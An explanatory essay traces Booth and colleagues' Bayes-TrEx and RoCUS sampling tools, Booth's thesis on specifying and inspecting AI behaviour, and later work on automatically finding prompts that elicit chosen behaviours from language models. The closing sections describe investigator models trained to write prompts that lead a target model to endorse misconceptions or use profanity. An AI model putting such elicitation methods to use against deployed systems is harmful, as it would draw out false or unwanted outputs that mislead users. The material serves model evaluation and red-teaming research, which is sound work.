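The last use concerns domain adaptation, which means making a model trained on one kind of data work on another. The group compared two digit classifiers. The baseline learned only from labelled photographs of house numbers. The other used ADDA (adversarial discriminative domain adaptation), which also draws on unlabelled handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset to make the model's internal features similar for both kinds of image. ADDA raised accuracy on MNIST from 61% to 71%.

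Booth and colleagues then searched for handwritten digits that each classifier classified with high confidence, and hand-labelled ten images per predicted digit. The baseline was right on 80 of 100 and ADDA on 72, the reverse of their earlier order. They took this as a sign that ADDA is more overconfident than the baseline.

The 8-point gap between ADDA and the baseline could be due to chance. For two independent sets of 100 images, it is about 1.3 standard errors, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 4 points in ADDA's favour to 20 points in the baseline's. Samples from a random walk also tend to resemble one another, which widens the interval.

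Most of the gap comes from the digit 1. Among images that each model confidently classified as a 1, ADDA was right on 0 of 10 and the baseline on 6 of 10. On the other nine digits combined, ADDA was right on 72 of 90 and the baseline on 74. The images ADDA misclassified as 1s were actually 0s. If the two models were equally accurate when predicting a 1, a difference this large would occur only about 1% of the time, though it is less surprising because 1 was picked as the most extreme of ten digits. This is good evidence that ADDA confidently misclassifies some 0s as 1s. How often it does so is unknown, because the test used ten images for each predicted digit regardless of how common such predictions are.

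MNIST has 10,000 labelled test images, so a simpler check would have been to measure each model's accuracy on the test images it classified with high confidence. The paper does not report this check.

### Wrong labels in the test sets

The group found 84 confident mistakes in the MNIST test set and 802 in the Fashion-MNIST test set, again with a threshold of 85%. An early version of the paper put both classifiers' accuracy at about 99%. That figure cannot be right for Fashion-MNIST unless the team later retrained the classifier, because 802 errors alone bring its accuracy below 92%.

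They then looked at the images and concluded that many of the supposed mistakes were labelling errors. For MNIST, they judged 60 of the 84 to be mislabelled, leaving 24 genuine mistakes. This matters to the argument for the method because it suggests that the test set contains even fewer confident mistakes than it first appeared to.

A larger check gave a very different count. For *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag 100 suspicious images in the same MNIST test set and showed each to five crowd workers. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it, and found 15 wrong labels. Some wrong labels may lie outside the 100, but such an algorithm tends to flag images on which a classifier confidently contradicts the label. If 15 is about right, at least about 69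 of the 84 mistakes were the classifier's. The two teams' standards may differ on badly written digits, but Northcutt and colleagues used independent judges and a stated rule, so their count deserves more weight.

For Fashion-MNIST, the researchers checked a sample of 93 mistakes, and their counts disagree. In the paper's text, 42 are mislabelled, which matches the table's total of 51 genuine errors. But the table's counts for the ten classes add up to 41 genuine errors, which leaves 52 mislabelled, the figure in the appendix. Only 52 fits the statement that most of the errors came from wrong labels.

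Fashion-MNIST does contain mislabelled images. In *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets*, Müller and Markert (2019) reviewed 180 training images whose labels a trained network had given very low probability, and judged 64 of them mislabelled. They selected their images differently and from another part of the dataset, so their result can't show whether 42 or 52 is correct.

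### Whether people understood the classifier better

Booth and colleagues define transparency as a user's correct understanding and expectation of how a model behaves, but none of their experiments measured this. They recruited no participants and interpreted the images themselves, including the importance of legs for recognising trousers. The results show that the search can find certain inputs, which is a necessary step, but a person could look at all of them and still be no better at predicting the classifier's behaviour.

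A direct test would show one group of people the sampled images and another group ordinary test images, then ask both to predict the classifier's answers on new inputs. Asking participants whether they felt better informed would not be enough. In their ethics statement, Booth and colleagues cite a 1978 psychology study as evidence that even nonsensical explanations can make people more compliant. They also warn that users might trust a model too much if the search finds nothing bad.

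## From classifiers to robots, Booth's thesis and later searches, 2021 to 2026

A classifier gives one list of probabilities for each input, while a robot controller, the program that decides how a robot moves, produces a sequence of movements. An engineer may care how smooth or direct those movements are, as well as whether the robot reaches its destination. *RoCUS* (Robot Controller Understanding via Sampling), by Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2020), adapted Bayes-TrEx to robot controllers. The group, which now included Nadia Figueroa, presented the work at the Conference on Robot Learning in 2021.

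### Searching for robot tasks

RoCUS searches for tasks instead of images. A task t might be an arrangement of obstacles for a navigation robot, or a point to reach for a robot arm. The user supplies a distribution π(t) of the tasks the robot is likely to face. Running the controller on a task gives a trajectory τ, and a behavior function b(τ, t) reduces that trajectory to one number, such as its average distance from the nearest obstacle.

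In matching mode, the user names a target value b* and the search samples from

p(t, τ | target) ∝ π(t) × p(τ | t) × exp(−(b(τ, t) − b*)² / 2σ²).

The last factor is the Gaussian relaxation from Bayes-TrEx. The middle factor matters only for controllers that make random choices, for which RoCUS searches over the controller's random numbers along with the task.

A hand-set σ of 0.05 makes sense for probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1, but it would be useless for average jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes), which stayed below 0.002 in the group's navigation tests. The user of RoCUS therefore chooses a share α, and the method picks the σ for which that share of ordinary runs falls between b* − √3σ and b* + √3σ. The √3 comes from replacing the Gaussian with a flat window that has the same standard deviation. A search that accepted all runs inside the window and no others would keep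 exactly the share α of ordinary runs. The Gaussian has no sharp cutoff, so in practice the share is approximate. Switching from metres to centimetres changes σ but doesn't affect the samples.

This gives the engineer some sense of scale, which Bayes-TrEx did not. With α at 0.05, the samples represent roughly the 5% of ordinary runs nearest the target, and σ measures how close those runs are to it. But someone must first run the controller on enough ordinary tasks to estimate the window. For a behavior that appears once in 100,000 runs, that would take several hundred thousand runs.

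Maximal mode is for targets such as "as jerky as possible", which have no natural value to match. RoCUS expresses the behavior as b₀, the number of standard deviations above its average, converts it to β = 1 / (1 + e^(−b₀)), which lies between 0 and 1, and sets the target at β = 1. Suppose the behavior follows a bell curve over ordinary tasks and α is 0.1, which makes σ about 0.126. An average run then gets about 0.04% of the weight of a perfect match, a run two standard deviations above average gets 64%, and one at three gets 93%. Runs at three deviations get less than one and a half times the weight of runs at two but are far less common, so the samples mostly show strong but fairly typical cases. To find minimal behavior, the user flips the sign of b₀.

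Robot simulators rarely provide gradients, so RoCUS uses the Metropolis random walk. Each search drew 10,000 samples, discarded the first half, and took one to three hours on an ordinary computer with one graphics card.

### What the robot searches found

In the first set of experiments, Zhou and colleagues studied three controllers for a point-sized robot crossing a square arena from the lower left corner to the upper right, past randomly placed obstacles. The dynamical-system controller steers the robot towards the goal and adjusts its direction to avoid obstacles. The imitation learner is a neural network trained on example paths. The planner grows a tree of random collision-free moves until the tree reaches the goal.

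| Behavior sought | Dynamical system | Imitation learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least deviation from a straight line | 0.256 → 0.084 | 0.378 → 0.301 | 0.470 → 0.162 |
| Least distance from obstacles | 0.309 → 0.229 | 0.262 → 0.218 | 0.312 → 0.241 |
| Greatest distance from obstacles | 0.309 → 0.611 | 0.262 → 0.387 | 0.312 → 0.442 |

Each cell gives the average over ordinary tasks, then the average over sampled ones. The arena is 2.4 units wide. Every average changed in the intended direction. For straightness, the imitation learner's average changed least, and its sampled runs still strayed further from the line than the dynamical-system controller's ordinary runs.

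The obstacle maps are more informative than the averages. As expected, the straightest runs for the dynamical-system controller had an open corridor along the diagonal, but they also tended to have obstacles at its two ends. This controller keeps steering around an obstacle after passing it, so a well-placed obstacle can keep the robot on a straight path.

The imitation learner's straightest runs mostly passed on the left, although the network's architecture has no built-in preference for either side. Zhou and colleagues restarted the search many times and got the same result, so an unlucky random walk is unlikely to explain it. They attribute the bias to randomness in the example paths or in the training, but do not separate the two. They report the bias from plots and do not count left and right passes in ordinary runs, so it could be stronger or weaker outside the straightest cases. The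 learner also passed close to obstacles. The cause is clearer here, because the group had smoothed the example paths in a way that pulled them tight around corners. Passing that close would be risky for a real robot with imprecise sensors or motors.

In the second set of experiments, a seven-jointed arm had to reach random points under a T-shaped divider on a table. The dynamical-system controller always succeeded when the researchers simulated only the hand, but it succeeded less than 15% of the time with the whole arm. They searched for the targets where the hand finished closest, and all of them were on the left. The controller steered the hand clear of the divider, but the forearm or elbow caught on the edge, which was more likely on the right because of the arm's structure. The researchers fixed this by increasing the clearance at the divider's edges from 10 to 20 centimetres, which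 pushed the whole arm further out. A new search then found targets on both sides where the hand finished close.

Zhou and colleagues describe the improvement as drastic but give no success rate for the repaired controller. The search may also have been unnecessary, because a few hundred random targets would have included a fair number of successes, and plotting them would probably have shown the same lopsided pattern.

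The group compared RoCUS with a simple alternative, running the controller on N random tasks and keeping the k most extreme. The top k missed the diagonal corridor when N was small, and when N was large they showed only the emptiest corridors and lost the obstacles at the ends. Selecting by rank also treats every run above the cut-off alike and throws away near misses.

These are fair criticisms of a badly chosen k, but the narrowing comes from raising N while k stays fixed. Fixing the ratio k/N would keep a constant share of ordinary runs, which is roughly what α does. Weighting each random run with the Gaussian that RoCUS uses would also easily remove the hard cut-off. With α at 0.1, 10,000 random runs would put about 1,000 independent cases inside the window, while the 5,000 samples that the walk keeps are correlated. The walk should do better when α is small, but the paper doesn't compare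 it with weighted random runs, so how small is unclear.

### Specify, inspect, model, revise

When MIT publicised both tools in March 2021, Booth said their purpose was to make interaction between people and AI safer. Booth said in Gordon (2021), *More transparency and understanding into machine behaviors*, that people should be able to predict what these systems will do and, most critically, "to anticipate and circumvent failures". In the Harvard SEAS profile, Booth explained that a person can use the tool to generate new data and check whether the model's behavior matches their expectations.

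That check works only if the person has told the system what they want and can form a correct picture from the examples. Booth's MIT thesis, *Building Blocks for Human-AI Alignment* (2024), addresses both conditions. Booth names four things people must be able to do easily with an AI system: specify what it should do, inspect what it learned, model its behavior mentally, and revise the specification. Bayes-TrEx and RoCUS make up the "inspect" part.

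The "specify" part concerns reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores each situation. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with training in the field to write one for a small grid game. Food lies in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and on every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The goal is for the agent to spend as few of the 200 steps hungry as possible. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm and its settings, and to assign a reward to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

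Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted rewards that failed to express the goal in at least one layout of the game. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. This ranking of situations looks sensible, but the agent adds up its rewards over time, so its best plan is to stand at the water and drink forever. Most participants (83%) ranked situations this way, while only 30% mentioned rewards accumulating.

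The differences between layouts show why learned behavior needs inspecting across many tasks. Of the 30 reward functions, 25 worked when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners. A designer who tested an agent only in the easier layout would have approved 11 faulty reward functions. The researchers could check all 12 of this game's layouts, but a robot usually has too many possible tasks to list, so a search such as RoCUS becomes useful.

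"Expert" is a generous description of the participants, since seven were advanced undergraduates and an in-depth course on the subject was enough to qualify. This loose standard probably raised the failure rate somewhat, although the game was far simpler than a real task. Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants (15 of the 22 they could assess) overfitted their reward functions to a particular algorithm. This figure depends heavily on a lenient definition, which counted a participant as overfitting if any reward function they had tried beat their final choice on any of three standard algorithms by 20,000 points, or 2% of the theoretical maximum.

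### Learning from contrasting examples

The "model" part of the thesis is about how people come to picture a system by watching it. It is based on *Revisiting Human-Robot Teaching and Learning Through the Lens of Human Concept Learning* (Booth, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), which applies two theories from psychology to 35 earlier papers on people and robots. According to the first, people learn by analogy with things they know, and seeing two cases side by side makes them easier to compare. According to the second, the Variation Theory of Learning, examples should come in a set order. The learner first sees the same thing repeated, then the important feature changing while all else stays fixed (contrast), then that feature staying fixed while other things change (generalization), and finally everything varying at once.

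For robots, contrast means showing a viewer how different controllers handle the same scene. RoCUS instead shows one controller in many scenes. The review credits it for overlaying the trajectories and obstacles, which helps the viewer find the common pattern. In their RoCUS paper, Zhou and colleagues had already suggested that later work could add contrast by using a behavior function that measures how two controllers' trajectories differ on the same task.

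Bayes-TrEx has a similar weakness. A shoe that the classifier calls a bag and one that it classifies correctly may differ in shape, shade and size, so a viewer can't tell which difference matters. The CLEVR test comes much closer to contrast because it removed one object at a time.

The evidence for this advice comes mostly from classrooms. In one study that Booth and colleagues cite, novices learning to negotiate applied a lesson better after comparing two cases than after studying them separately. In another, students did best on statistics problems after studying several examples with the same structure but different surface details. The evidence from robotics is more limited. People who watched a robot reach for varied goals became better at predicting its motion, but by less than the experimenters had hoped. None of the 35 papers followed the full sequence, so whether it would help people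 understand robots remains untested.

In MIT News' *How to help humans understand robots*, Booth argues that people need "negative examples to understand what the robot is not". The article also describes Booth's plan to rebuild some of the reviewed experiments around the theories. Bayes-TrEx had no user study, and adding one would have been a natural place to begin.

"Revise" is the least developed part. Before finishing the thesis, Booth listed two open questions in a summary, *Aligning Robot Behaviors with Human Intents by Exposing Learned Behaviors* (2023): how to combine the components so that people can improve their specifications step by step, and how a robot might infer what someone meant from a faulty specification. The thesis abstract describes the closing discussion of revision as speculation. In the May 2024 talk *Building Human-AI Alignment*, Booth presented specification, inspection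 and modeling, but not revision.

The repaired arm is the closest to a worked example. The researchers searched, found a fault, changed a safety margin in the controller and searched again. But they had built that controller themselves, which made the fix much easier than working out which number in a reward function made a trained agent misbehave.

Booth is now an assistant professor of computer science at Brown University, studying how people write specifications for AI systems and judge whether the systems have learned from them, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Serena Booth*.

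### Searching for prompts

People can give a language model a practically endless variety of prompts. Researchers have long had automated ways to find prompts that produce a chosen response, but the best-known ones often return gibberish. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead trained one language model, the investigator, to write natural-language prompts that make another, the target, behave in a specified way.

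The parts correspond closely to those of Bayes-TrEx, but the two methods draw samples very differently. The last row of the table describes a benchmark that tests such samplers.

| Work | Data distribution | Target | Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-TrEx | Images from a generator or renderer | A prediction | MCMC |
| RoCUS | Robot tasks | A value of a measured behavior, or its extreme | MCMC |
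| Investigator agents | Text that the target model finds probable | An exact response, or a description that a judge model checks | A trained language model |
| PosteriorBench | A model's responses to one fixed prompt | A yes-or-no test | Whichever method is being tested |

Training rewards the investigator for making the target response y likely, writing varied prompts, and writing prompts x to which the target model assigns high probability. When the last two rewards each have a weight of 1, the ideal investigator samples exactly from the posterior, which is proportional to p(x) × p(y | x).

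In an experiment on reproducing ordinary web text, Li and colleagues gave variety a weight of 0.6 and plausibility a weight of 0.1. The ideal investigator then samples in proportion to p(x)^(1/6) × p(y | x)^(5/3). If two prompts are equally likely to produce the text but one is 1,000 times less plausible, it is sampled about a third as often as the other, compared with a thousandth as often under the posterior.

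The investigator first learns to guess prompts from responses, using ordinary prompts and the target model's replies. The researchers then train it on chosen targets, reinforcing the prompts that work best. After this stage alone, some investigators settled on asking the model to repeat the desired text, so further rounds penalise strategies found in earlier ones. This training takes a lot of compute, but the trained investigator can write prompts for a new target immediately, while Bayes-TrEx has to start a new walk for each target.

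One test used common misconceptions, such as the belief that the colour red angers bulls. The investigator had to find prompts that led Llama-3.1 8B, a fairly small model, to support the false belief. The investigator succeeded for 85% of 3,600 targets, with 25 attempts at each. The first stage of training alone had reached 82%, so the later stages added little here.

The 85% doesn't measure how often ordinary users would receive false answers. The same Llama model also served as the judge, so its judgments may reflect the misconceptions it was checking for. Some of the successes are also debatable. One prompt was a dramatic first-person account of a vampire bite, and the model continued the story. Scoring that as a factual error is a bit like marking a classifier's label for an ambiguous digit as wrong.

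Li and colleagues measured success and variety, but not how closely a trained sampler matches the posterior. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) measured that match directly in *PosteriorBench*, on a simpler problem. They fixed the prompt and used each method to sample the responses that show a given behavior, such as using a profane word. The same mathematics applies to sampling prompts if a second model simulates the users, but the benchmark doesn't test that case. In their survey of earlier work, they traced the problem to controlled text generation and estimating rare outputs, and did not mention Bayes-TrEx.

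To get a true posterior for comparison, the researchers drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts from a small model and kept the ones that showed the target behavior. They then scored each method on 21 tasks, where the behavior's frequency ranged from one in ten responses to one in 100,000. One score penalizes a sampler for missing true examples, and another for producing unlikely ones. No method matched the true posterior closely with little compute. Samplers built from special instructions, or from direct changes to the model's internal activity, stopped improving after about 100,000 model runs. Samplers trained on true examples caught up after about a million, but those examples first have to be collected by brute force, which a search is meant to avoid.

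These results also show how much Bayes-TrEx benefits from working on classifiers. A yes-or-no behavior, like an exact level set, gives a sampler no sign that it is getting closer. Booth's group could relax the target because a classifier outputs a probability for every class. Xun and colleagues deliberately withheld graded scores, arguing that someone would have to design a suitable one for each behavior. Others are trying to build such scores. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes using a separate model to propose responses and computing from them a lower bound on the behavior's probability. This bound gives the investigator a smoother reward when the behavior almost never appears.

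A good sampler could also help estimate how often a behavior occurs, which a Bayes-TrEx run does not. If the sampler gives the probability with which it produced each output, a researcher can compare that with the output's probability under the original model and correct for the oversampling. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses MCMC to estimate the probability of responses orders of magnitude rarer than ordinary sampling can detect.
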